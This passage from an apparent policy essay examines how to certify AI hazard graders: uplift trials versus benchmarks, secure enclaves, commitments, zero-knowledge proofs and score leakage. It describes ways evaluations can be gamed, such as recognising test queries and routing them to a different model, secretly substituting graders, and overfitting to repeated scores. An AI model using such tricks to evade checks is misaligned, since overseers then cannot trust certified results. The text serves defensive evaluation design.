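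The trial's outcome is also a surrogate for the real risk. Ho and Berg point out that a trial may overestimate the risk if the task is too simple or if the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and may underestimate it because real attackers could have more time and stronger motives. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that AI raised success on the core tasks from 5% to 25%. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has measured how laboratory success relates to the risk of an outbreak.

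Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A reader of a SecureBio article on the subject noted that positive results should stay relevant longer than negative ones. If one model clearly helps novices, its more capable successors presumably will too, but a finding of no significant help is little evidence about the next model.

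The relationship between grades and success might change more slowly than the success rate itself. A wrong choice of DNA pieces will ruin the experiment whichever model suggests it. But people are learning to use AI better, and 40% of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. If future novices do so routinely, the same text could lead to success more often. A certifier would need to repeat the calibration occasionally to detect such a change.

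### Trials or benchmarks

The argument for treating trials as the strongest evidence is that they include the people using the AI. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone scored 0.49 on a molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 0.25, so even on a written test the models' own scores overstated how well people did with their help. Random assignment also separates the effect of AI from the ability of its users. METR's author adds that benchmarks were reassuring only while AI did worse than experts, which it no longer does on most of them. The author proposes running trials at least twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model.

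The opposing case is mostly practical. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks benchmarks above theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials, and compares them to the test-tube studies that come before clinical trials of a drug. Developers can repeat a benchmark on every model before release, when they may have only days or weeks to decide. Poor results can also help rule out a danger if the testers tried hard to get the model to perform well. Trials can also mislead, because readers may take a negative result to mean "no risk" when it means, in SecureBio's words, "this design can't see the risk".

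The two sides disagree about costs. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large trial costs millions. METR puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another widely used biology benchmark, at $2.9 million, which is more than the Active Site trial cost. METR also argues that a benchmark becomes much less useful once models outperform experts, which often happens within months. METR's figures suggest that trials are less expensive than people often assume, but SecureBio has the better argument about repeated testing, since running an existing benchmark on a new model requires no laboratory or recruits.

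They agree on more than this suggests. SecureBio wants researchers to look for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. A few good trials would show which benchmark results correlate with real success, and developers could then use those benchmarks between trials. This is also the most sensible arrangement for a certifier, but it works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. METR's author acknowledges that the plan fails for irreversible releases, such as models anyone can download.

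Benchmarks are also becoming more like real laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the marks. The reference answers reflect what a working scientist decided to do, which is better than an invented question, but a rubric still determines the score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which a model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plans how to check its results. Neither test involves a person who might misunderstand the model's answer, so both would still need a trial to show how their scores relate to success.

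### What stored transcripts could show now

A certifier could start without waiting for another trial. Active Site's records for the 77 participants who had AI include their conversations, notebooks and progress through 22 steps, and Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that researchers can use these records to reconstruct what people did and when. If the certifier can get access to the transcripts, it could run a hazard grader on them with some computing time and a few weeks of expert work.

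The choice of DNA pieces is the best place to begin because it has a checkable answer and the results split almost evenly, with 33 participants right and 27 wrong. The grader would score the advice that each person received before the last attempt. The certifier would then pair each participant who chose correctly with each who didn't, and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the correct participant had the better-graded advice. Guessing would give 50%. If the grader reached 75%, the 95% interval would run from about 63% to 87%, enough to show that the grades carry some information.

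Next, the certifier would check whether grades for the practical advice predict which 12 of the 29 participants with the right pieces and method succeeded. The interval around the same 75% would then run from about 56% to 94%. Cell culture has more data, with 53 successes and 24 failures among the 77. There the certifier should also check whether the grader predicts success better than simpler information, such as how many questions a person asked or their score on a reasoning test. In the group without AI, a higher score on that test went with nearly twice the odds of success.

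This calibration would be only partial. Participants were not randomly assigned to better or worse answers, so the pattern could arise because careful people both got better answers and did better at the task. All the answers came from 2025 models, so the result might not hold for current ones. With 77 people, the certifier could reject a grader whose scores don't predict success, but could not reliably estimate the chance of success at each score. A clear failure would be the most useful result, because a grader that can't distinguish good advice from bad on a question with a known answer is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

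The certifier could also send the participants' questions to a current model, grade the new answers and predict how many people would now choose correctly. This works best for the first question in a conversation, since a different answer would have led to different follow-up questions. If the certifier registered its prediction before the next trial began, the trial's results would test the grader.

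## Running the test while both sides keep their secrets

To test a grader, a certifier has to run it on a sealed test set. The holder of the test set doesn't want hazardous items on the developer's computers, and the developer doesn't want to give away the grader, which may contain an expensive AI model and could help an attacker refine hazardous text.

Until recently, either the evaluators normally had to hand over their prompts, or the developer had to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). A certifier can also ask trusted people to handle both, or use a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted in use and proves which software it is running.

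### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the holder learns | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader goes to the test-set holder | The result | The whole grader and its verdicts | The developer trusts the holder to protect the grader and run it correctly |
| The items go to the developer | The items, but not the labels | The grader's verdicts | The holder trusts the developer to delete the items and to run the real grader |
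| Cleared staff run the test at a secure site | The result | The result | Both trust the staff and the site |
| Both load their material into an enclave | The result | The result | Both trust the chip maker and the software inside the enclave |

The simplest arrangement is to send the grader to the holder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a similar programme in July 2026. Under its road map, outside organisations will supply unpublished datasets, developers will submit models, and NIST will run the tests as a neutral party and publish the scores (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST aims eventually to handle controlled but unclassified information, so the programme is not ready for the most dangerous items.

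A developer could easily give a small classifier to the body that holds the test. But many graders are a prompt and a rubric given to a large commercial model, so that body would need the model's weights too. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. The grader's developer may not have the weights either. The judge in the FUSE study, for example, was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which researchers outside OpenAI can use only as a service.

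Evaluators send the test items to the developer whenever they test a model over the internet. Many AI companies offer "zero data retention", but Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that customers have no evidence that the software enforces it. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers, and said that some of the failures affected requests marked for zero retention.

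The developer also controls which grader produces the verdicts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company could recognise specially constructed test queries and send only those to the model it claims to be running. The same could happen in a grader test, because three hundred weapons questions arriving in one afternoon would be easy to recognise.

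Having cleared staff run the test at a secure site may be the only way to test a grader on some classified nuclear items. A partial precedent is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to NIST, CAISI has agreements with frontier developers that let the government evaluate models before their public release. However, few people have both the clearance and the technical skill, and they would have to repeat the work for every new version of a grader. Everyone else would have to trust their report of which grader they ran and how it scored.

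### How an enclave works

The main advantage of an enclave is that neither side has to show its material to a person on the other side. Trask and colleagues built theirs to test models, but the same steps would work for a grader:

1. **Hardware keys.** The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts the enclave's memory.
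2. **Measured software.** As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash.
3. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report containing these hashes. The developer and the holder each check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. The report also includes a random number that each party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new, and a fresh public key for encrypting whatever they send to the enclave.
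4. **Approval of code.** The developer submits the code that runs the grader, and the holder submits the code that compares verdicts with labels. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. They can prepare it beforehand using a mock grader and mock items.
5. **Execution.** The grader, items and labels travel into the enclave over encrypted connections, and the approved code runs.
6. **Release of the result.** Only the agreed result leaves, such as the number of hazardous items the grader missed and the number of harmless ones it flagged. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the memory key.

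A hash in the attestation report is only useful if the parties know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the software is open source and has reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the source code gets the same file and the same hash. A single independent programmer could then expose a substituted program. The lowest-level software on the chip is closed, so both sides have to trust the chip's maker for that part.

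Approving code is harder when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting a developer black out sections of its code, as long as a program first confirms that those sections use only functions from an approved list. The list might include matrix multiplication but no functions that can send data over a network.

Whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off. Trask and colleagues consider this the host's only special privilege, but a developer hosting the test could use it to stop a run that was going badly and start again. If the certifier recorded each run in a public log before it began, an abandoned run would at least be visible.

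Enclaves can also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of one enclave-based service found 28 issues, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to trust, but they acknowledge that one broken enclave could then leak the data. For hazardous items, that risk would outweigh the benefit, because a developer can replace a stolen grader but nobody can recall a leaked item. Repeating the test on other hardware with only the least dangerous items would be safer.

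### What the pilots tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its users cannot see. The partners used public stand-ins for the secret material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's questions.

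Preparing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had anything to lose if the protection failed.

In the 2026 pilots, the model weights and the test prompts were both secret. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered CBRN weapons, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's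 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

The technical report doesn't give any scores or the number of prompts the evaluators used. It puts the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not the pilots. Still, cost has clearly become less of an obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues ran their 2025 prototype on ordinary processors because its enclave could not use a graphics chip. They put its cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a graphics chip, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the graphics chip, imply a ratio of about 48.

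Trask and colleagues acknowledge limits in the 2026 work. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary methods from the model's software would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

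These limits matter more in combination. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect and vouched for the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to access the data, but this assumes the evaluator can check the software independently, and AVERI partly relied on Google for that check. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, but a certifier should want a different cloud provider and an attestation service that the developer doesn't control.

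The pilots also tested a model and did not certify a grader. AVERI staff decrypted Gemini's responses and judged them. In MLCommons' regular benchmark, specialised "evaluator models" judge the responses, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. The staff's judgements could be a starting point for testing these automated graders. AVERI could put the same responses into an enclave with the evaluator models and compare the models' verdicts with its own.

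The US government has begun to look at the same technology. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, the software from both sets of pilots, and the research will inform voluntary standards. The notice mentions national security as one reason for confidentiality but does not announce any test of a hazard grader.

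### When the grader is the object tested

A grader is easier to test in an enclave than a model is, in one respect. In AVERI's pilot, the responses had to leave the enclave because people still had to judge them. A sealed test set for graders already has labels, so the approved code can compare the grader's scores with them inside the enclave and release only the totals.

Specifying exactly what is under test takes more care. The developer should compute one hash over everything that can affect a verdict:

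*G* = hash(weights, prompt, rubric, settings, code)

The settings include the flagging threshold, how much randomness the model uses, how many times it grades each item and how the software combines the results. Numerical precision is also a setting, because developers often round a model's weights to save memory. In a test by Schnabl and colleagues, a heavily rounded model answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version, although the two also differed in how much text they could take in. Two more runs of the rounded model outside the enclave gave 52.6% and 48.6%, and Schnabl and colleagues attributed the differences to random sampling. An enclave can prove that a rounded model came from a particular full-precision one, but it can't prove that the two would grade items the same way.

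Safety filters around the model can also change the verdicts, for instance by blocking a hazardous item before the grader sees it. An enclave that contains only the model would leave those filters out, so the grader might do better in the test than in deployment. The developer should load the filters into the enclave too or show that the deployed grader runs without them.

If another company owns the model, that company also has to take part. It could load the weights while the grader's developer loads the prompt and rubric. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would not require a third party.

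Safety training may also make a model refuse to grade the very items that matter most. Suppose a test set has 300 hazardous items, of which the grader flags 228, passes 12 and refuses to grade 60. Its sensitivity depends on how the certifier counts the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Count as flags | 288 / 300 | 96% |
| Leave out | 228 / 240 | 95% |
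| Count as misses | 228 / 300 | 76% |

The certifier should count the grader's refusals the way the deployed software does. If a live filter blocks a conversation whenever the grader gives no verdict, the right figure is 96%. If a script for marking test answers records a refusal as zero, the right figure is 76%. Leaving refusals out would be misleading in both cases.

Nobody can look inside the enclave to find out what went wrong, so the approved code should count refusals and unreadable outputs separately for hazardous and harmless items. A rehearsal with harmless mock items would catch formatting errors but probably not refusals. The developer should therefore rehearse on hazardous text it already holds before using up a sealed test set.

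### Checking which grader is in use

After getting a certificate, a developer might switch to a cheaper grader, or change a setting without realising that it matters. Either change is difficult to detect from outside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies companies that secretly replace an advertised AI model, including those that use the substitute for only a random share of requests. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), substituting a small share is hard to detect and still worthwhile for the company, since it saves money while leaving most responses unchanged. Honest companies also run the same model in different ways, so an auditor who compares a service with one reference setup may wrongly suspect substitution. Specifying the settings in the certificate would largely prevent developers from using such differences as an excuse.

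The strongest check is to run the live grader in an enclave too. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave compares the hash of its loaded model with the hash in the published audit and stops if they differ. Each response comes with an attestation that links it to the model and the audit result. Public logs of attestations and code changes let an auditor check later what was running on a particular day (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

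A developer that won't run its live grader in an enclave could accept spot checks. It would record a hash of each input and output at the time, so that it couldn't rewrite them later. The certifier would then pick *k* past decisions at random and rerun the certified grader on them. If a share *ρ* of the decisions came from a substitute and every check were conclusive, the chance of finding at least one would be

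1 − (1 − *ρ*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *ρ* at 5%, the certifier would need 59 checks for a 95% chance of catching the substitution. But a substitute will usually give the same verdict as the certified grader. If the two agree on 90% of items, only one check in 200 will reveal a difference, and the certifier will need about 600 checks. Recording the grader's full written output would help because two models rarely produce identical text. The certifier would still have to allow for small numerical differences between machines, which can change the certified grader's wording.

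### Committing to the items and labels

The test-set holder could cheat as well. If a grader missed 12 hazardous items, a holder who wanted it to pass could relabel them as harmless, while one who wanted it to fail could substitute harder items and run the test again. A cryptographic commitment would expose either change. Before the test, the holder publishes

*C* = hash(*s*, items, labels, cut-off, pass mark)

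where *s* is a long, secret random number. Anyone who later has permission to see the set and *s* can recompute the hash. Changing even one label would give a different *C*, and finding another set with the same *C* is computationally infeasible. Without *s*, somebody who knew ten of the items could hash all 1,024 possible combinations of hazardous and harmless labels and see which one matched a commitment to those ten.

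Checking a single hash of the whole set requires revealing every item. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes commitments that let the holder reveal chosen items and keep the rest secret. A common method is the Merkle tree. The holder hashes each item together with its label and a random number unique to that item, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To reveal one item out of 3,300, the holder provides the item, its label, its random number and 12 other hashes, which disclose nothing about the remaining items. An arbitrator could therefore settle a dispute over one label without seeing the rest of the set.

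A holder could still prepare several test sets, publish a commitment to each, and later choose the one that suits it. The certifier should accept only one dated commitment per test. It could also require the holder to commit to a large pool of items, from which the test is drawn at random. The developer would publish *G* before the draw, so it could not adapt the grader to the chosen items. The developer and the holder would each commit to a secret number, then reveal the numbers and use their sum to select the items. Neither could steer the selection without knowing the other's number.

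The enclave's code can link these commitments to the outcome by hashing whatever each party loads. Its signed result might be "grader *G*, on test set *C*, missed 9 of 300 hazardous items and flagged 2 of 3,000 harmless ones." Schnabl and colleagues link the hashes of the model, test code and dataset to a score in this way and publish the record in a log.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

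A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. A developer publishes a hash of its model's weights and a proof that a model with those weights produced the claimed results. With an additional proof, the developer can hide the individual answers and release only the score. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including small language models.

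A major advantage of a zero-knowledge proof is that nobody has to trust a chip maker. The proof relies on mathematics, and anyone can check it within seconds. But whoever constructs it needs all the inputs to the calculation. A developer would have to see the test items, and a test-set holder would need the grader. A zero-knowledge proof therefore can't keep both secrets by itself.

Proving the score could still improve two of the arrangements. If the developer sent its grader to the holder, the holder could prove the score to everyone else, who would otherwise have to trust the holder. If both sides used an enclave, the code inside could produce a proof along with the result. A flaw in the chip might still leak the items, but an attacker could not use it to forge a score.

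Proving time depends heavily on the size of the grader. Xia and colleagues cite a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on a single graphics chip. If each item with its instructions is that long and the grader answers with one word, proving its verdicts on 3,300 items would take about 31 days on one chip, or about a day on 31 chips. A written explanation for each verdict would take longer.

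Newer methods may be much faster. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 300-token explanation for each of the 3,300 items would take a little over five hours, not counting any extra time for the items themselves. Proving time also need not rise in proportion to model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that its proving time rose about eightfold, from 16 to 131 seconds, as the model grew 104-fold to 13 billion parameters. Proofs are therefore becoming realistic for medium-sized graders, but the evidence does not yet cover graders built on the largest commercial models.

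Methods that need less computation give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all the intermediate values in a model's calculation, then opens a small sample for checking. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. The sample exposes some of the model's weights and intermediate values, so the method is better suited to spot checks on a deployed grader than to a test with hazardous items.

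*P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, publishes mathematical problems and has AI companies prove that their models' answers are correct without revealing the answers. This works because a computer can check the answers by calculation. The method doesn't carry over to hazard grading, because publishing hazardous questions would defeat the purpose of a sealed set and there is no formula for checking whether a text is dangerous.

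### When the labels are wrong

Attestation, commitments and proofs can establish that a particular grader, given particular items, produced a particular set of counts, but not that the labels are right. If an expert has labelled a dangerous response as harmless, the chip will still sign the resulting score. It will also sign a result from a faulty scoring program if both sides approved the program.

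An enclave also cannot show whether the test items leaked before the test. It protects them while the grader is running, but a panel member might have described them to the developer months earlier.

Secrecy makes wrong labels harder to find. Users of a public benchmark can notice and report mistakes, but hardly anyone can do this for a sealed set. A certifier could partly make up for this by appointing a few cleared specialists who had no part in the original labelling. They would choose positions in the Merkle tree at random, and the holder would have to open exactly those items, so it could not offer only its most carefully labelled ones. The specialists would label these items without seeing the original labels. If they sampled 60 items and agreed with every original label, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of disputed labels in the whole set at about 5%.

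## How much labels and results give away

A certifier has to publish something about a test, because nobody can rely on a result they can't see. But whatever it releases could give dangerous knowledge to someone who could misuse it (a hazard leak) or give answers to a developer who could tune a grader to them (a test leak). The certifier can repair a test leak by paying for new items, but nobody can undo a hazard leak.

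A document can help a developer cheat without helping an attacker, or the reverse. The labels on 3,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry homework and the news would be worthless to an attacker, but a developer that held the conversations could use the labels to fake perfect specificity. A detailed threat model would be little help to a developer trying to cheat, but it could help someone plan an attack. The Frontier Model Forum would share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and even there it would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private.

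### What each kind of material reveals

| Material | What an attacker could learn | What a developer could learn about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Almost nothing | A few bits of information per run |
| Score by category | Which kinds of hazard the grader tends to miss | Where its grader loses marks |
| Verdicts on individual items, marked right or wrong | Nothing without the texts, but a great deal with them | The whole answer key, if it has the texts |
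| Rubric | What experts think makes a text dangerous | The criteria behind the labels |
| Experts' reasons | How to correct a failed attempt | Why each label is what it is |
| Full text with labels | The hazardous material and a guide to the best of it | The entire test |

The table runs roughly from the safest material to the most dangerous, but the order depends on who receives the material. A rubric is riskier than a list of verdicts if the recipient is an attacker who doesn't have the texts. A developer that has the texts would be more tempted to misuse the verdicts, because memorising them raises its grader's score without improving the grader, whereas following a good rubric more closely does improve it.

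Scores by category are most sensitive for graders that filter live conversations, because the scores could show an attacker which subjects to try. They are less sensitive for graders that mark test answers, because attackers never have to get past those graders.

Even short explanations of experts' labels need careful handling, because a comment on a harmless answer can be more dangerous than the label on a hazardous one. For example, an expert might label an answer harmless "because step 6 uses too little of the reagent", which tells anyone who has the answer how to fix it.

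### A bare label beside a known text

Suppose someone has four versions of the ten-step Procedure P, and only one works. If they tried them in random order, they would need 2.5 attempts on average to find it. If version C is labeled "correct", they can skip the failed attempts, each of which might take weeks of laboratory work. The label carries only two bits of information and would be useless to someone without the four versions.

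The more candidate versions there are, the more failed attempts a label can spare the reader. If each of the ten steps had two plausible variants, there would be 1,024 possible versions, and one label could spare the reader up to 1,023 failures. The near-miss pairs that are best for exposing a careless grader are also among the riskiest items to release, because their labels distinguish a working version from a broken one.

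Publishing a label can do harm even if the labelled text is already public. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has a "no comment" policy for cleared employees who come across classified information in open literature, because a comment may draw attention to the information or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. A certifier would be making this kind of comment if it copied a passage from a website, had cleared nuclear experts label it and published the label.

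### Publishing the answers as hashes

One way to let anyone run a test without giving them the answers is to publish only a hash of each answer. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a protocol in which even the organiser never sees the answers:

1. Each expert writes questions with short answers, then hashes the answers. Before hashing, the expert combines each answer with its question. This is called salting, and it stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashed guesses that works for every question.
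2. The organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can, leave the rest blank, and return their answers in hashed form.
3. The organiser discards any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree. Matching hashes mean matching answers, so this removes disputed questions without revealing anything.
4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions in plain text with the hashed answers. A developer hashes its model's answers in the same way and counts the matches.

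The obvious attack is to hash a long list of guesses. To slow this down, Bricman uses a deliberately slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary computer. A yes-or-no question would still take only two minutes. A list of 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand. A language model that often has the right answer among its first hundred guesses would greatly shorten the search. Bricman replies that the aim is to make the search computationally demanding and unattractive, and that such a model already contained some of the knowledge.

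The protocol depends on honest reporting. A developer can report a score lower or higher than its model earned, and a model might withhold correct answers it could give. Exact matching also limits the protocol to questions whose answers have a single standard wording.

A more basic objection is that the questions can be dangerous even without answers, because a list of the ones experts consider decisive shows an attacker what to find out. Ackerman and colleagues restricted access to their ordered list of 117 tasks for this reason, though it contained no answers. Bricman acknowledges the problem and suggests mixing in false leads, but they make the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% by getting only those right. He also considers releasing the questions in stages, with the answers to one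 batch unlocking the next, but this would concentrate attention on the first batch.

The objection seems decisive for the most sensitive questions. It is weaker for proxy questions about safe organisms, but those need less secrecy anyway.

### Capping the honest score

*CapBencher*, a method for publishing benchmarks, addresses the test leak instead. Each question has several correct answers, and the published answer key lists one of them, chosen at random. Suppose a question asks for either the sum of 17 and 25 or that sum plus one. Both 42 and 43 are correct, and a coin toss decides which one goes in the answer key. A model that can add will match the key about half the time.

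A model that isn't cheating should not score much above 50% on the capped benchmark, so a higher score is a sign of cheating. On 1,000 questions, such a model would average about 500 matches and have roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of getting 560 or more. Capping the benchmark does not change the order in which it ranks models.

This does little to keep hazardous information from leaking. A reader who sees 43 in the key knows that the sum is 42 or 43. If a hazardous question has several correct answers, an attacker may need only one of them.

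Neither method suits a hazard grader that reads free text. The answer to each test item is one of two labels, so anyone could find the hashed answer in two guesses. Adding a secret random number would prevent this, but then developers could not check their own graders. CapBencher needs several correct answers to each question, while a response normally has one correct label. Both methods also require publishing the questions, which for a grader would have to include the hazardous responses.

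A certifier could still borrow CapBencher's alarm for a sealed test set. It could add 40 harmless items, label them by coin toss, and leave them out of the score. A grader whose developer hasn't seen the labels should match about 20 of them, whatever verdicts it gives, and has about one chance in 11,000 of matching 32 or more. This would expose a developer that had obtained the answer key, but not one that had tuned its grader using overall scores, because those scores would not depend on the 40 items.

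### What repeated scores reveal

Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent that kind of tuning. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark*, an earlier account of CapBencher, points out that private tests still allow overfitting through repeated queries and require trust in a single organisation.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, each equally likely to be hazardous or harmless, and the certifier reports the exact number that a grader gets right. There are 1,001 possible scores, so one score reveals at most

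log<sub>2</sub>(1,001) ≈ 10 bits

The answer key contains 1,000 bits, so even the best strategy needs at least about 100 runs to learn every label. The first run would reveal only about 6 bits, because most guesses score close to 500.

A much simpler strategy needs 1,000 runs. The developer submits any list of verdicts and notes the score, then changes the verdict on one item at a time. If the score rises, the new verdict is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After 999 changes, the developer can work out the last label from the original score. Bricman notes that the same strategy would work against a future hashmark that revealed only the number of correct answers.

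A certificate usually has to report two numbers, the hazards missed and the false alarms, which together reveal more about the answer key than a single score would. For a test with 300 hazardous and 3,000 harmless items, the pair can carry almost 20 bits per run. The answer key contains about 1,445 bits, so recovering all of it would take at least about 73 runs.

A developer can inflate its grader's score long before it knows every label. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine learning competitions in which entrants can see the test items but not the labels. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, this would raise a worthless classifier's score from 50% to about 57%. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 labels, the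 scores on those labels became badly inflated, while accuracy on 8,000 others stayed near 50%.

If the items remain in a secure enclave, the developer can't choose its grader's verdicts item by item, so neither strategy works directly. But the developer can still benefit from luck by submitting several versions of the grader. Suppose it submits 20 versions that each truly catch 95% of hazards, and their mistakes are independent. On 300 hazardous items, the best of the 20 would typically appear to catch about 97.3%. Real versions of one grader make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

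### Ways to limit the leak

Rounding scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded scores to 0.00001 when Blum and Hardt studied it. They showed that their attack works whenever the rounding is finer than about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items. That threshold is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items and 5.8 points for 300. A sensitivity score rounded to the nearest 6 points would be useless for checking a 95% standard.

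The coarsest useful result is a pass or a fail. An argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the effect of releasing so little easy to calculate. The risk of a misleading result grows in proportion to the number of different forms earlier feedback could have taken, because that number limits how many ways a developer can have adapted its next attempt. A developer that stops at its first pass has seen only fails before each new attempt, so there is only one possible history of feedback each time, and the total risk is the sum of the risks of the separate attempts.

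Suppose the certifier uses 300 hazardous items and allows no misses. A grader with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer makes ten attempts on the same items, the chance that such a grader passes at least once is at most 50%. To keep this overall chance at 5%, the certifier has to limit the chance of passing on each attempt to 0.5%, which takes at least 530 items.

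Repeated attempts remain a problem even with fresh items. If each of ten attempts used a new set of 300 items, the labels from earlier sets would be no help, but an unfit grader would still have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A certifier that allows retries therefore needs a stricter pass mark as well as new items, or a firm limit on the number of attempts.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 2 points, a first score of 90.3% appears as 90%. If the next version scores 91.1%, the developer still sees 90%. A third version scoring 92.6% clears the margin, so the developer sees 92%. The mechanism hides small lucky gains, so the developer can't build on them.

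In the worst case, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies an ordinary leaderboard's error by about 10, but the Ladder's by only about 1.4. The Ladder also did no harm when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where the ranking hardly changed.

But the Ladder would be dangerous as a basis for certificates, because it doesn't show when a grader gets worse. If an update lowered a grader's sensitivity from 92% to 80%, the Ladder would still report 92%. It also relies on each competitor using only one account, and developers could get around this by pooling their results. It is better suited to a practice service that helps developers improve their graders before the real test.

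The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, lets a developer ask whether a result on its practice set also holds on a secret set. If the two results are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, it receives an estimate of the secret-set result with random noise added. The number of questions the method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as the two results don't differ too often.

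The guarantee requires the practice items and the secret items to be random samples from the same source. That is feasible for harmless conversations, so a certifier could offer this service for false alarms. To offer it for missed hazards, the certifier would have to give the developer a representative sample of labelled hazardous text, which it was trying to avoid disclosing.

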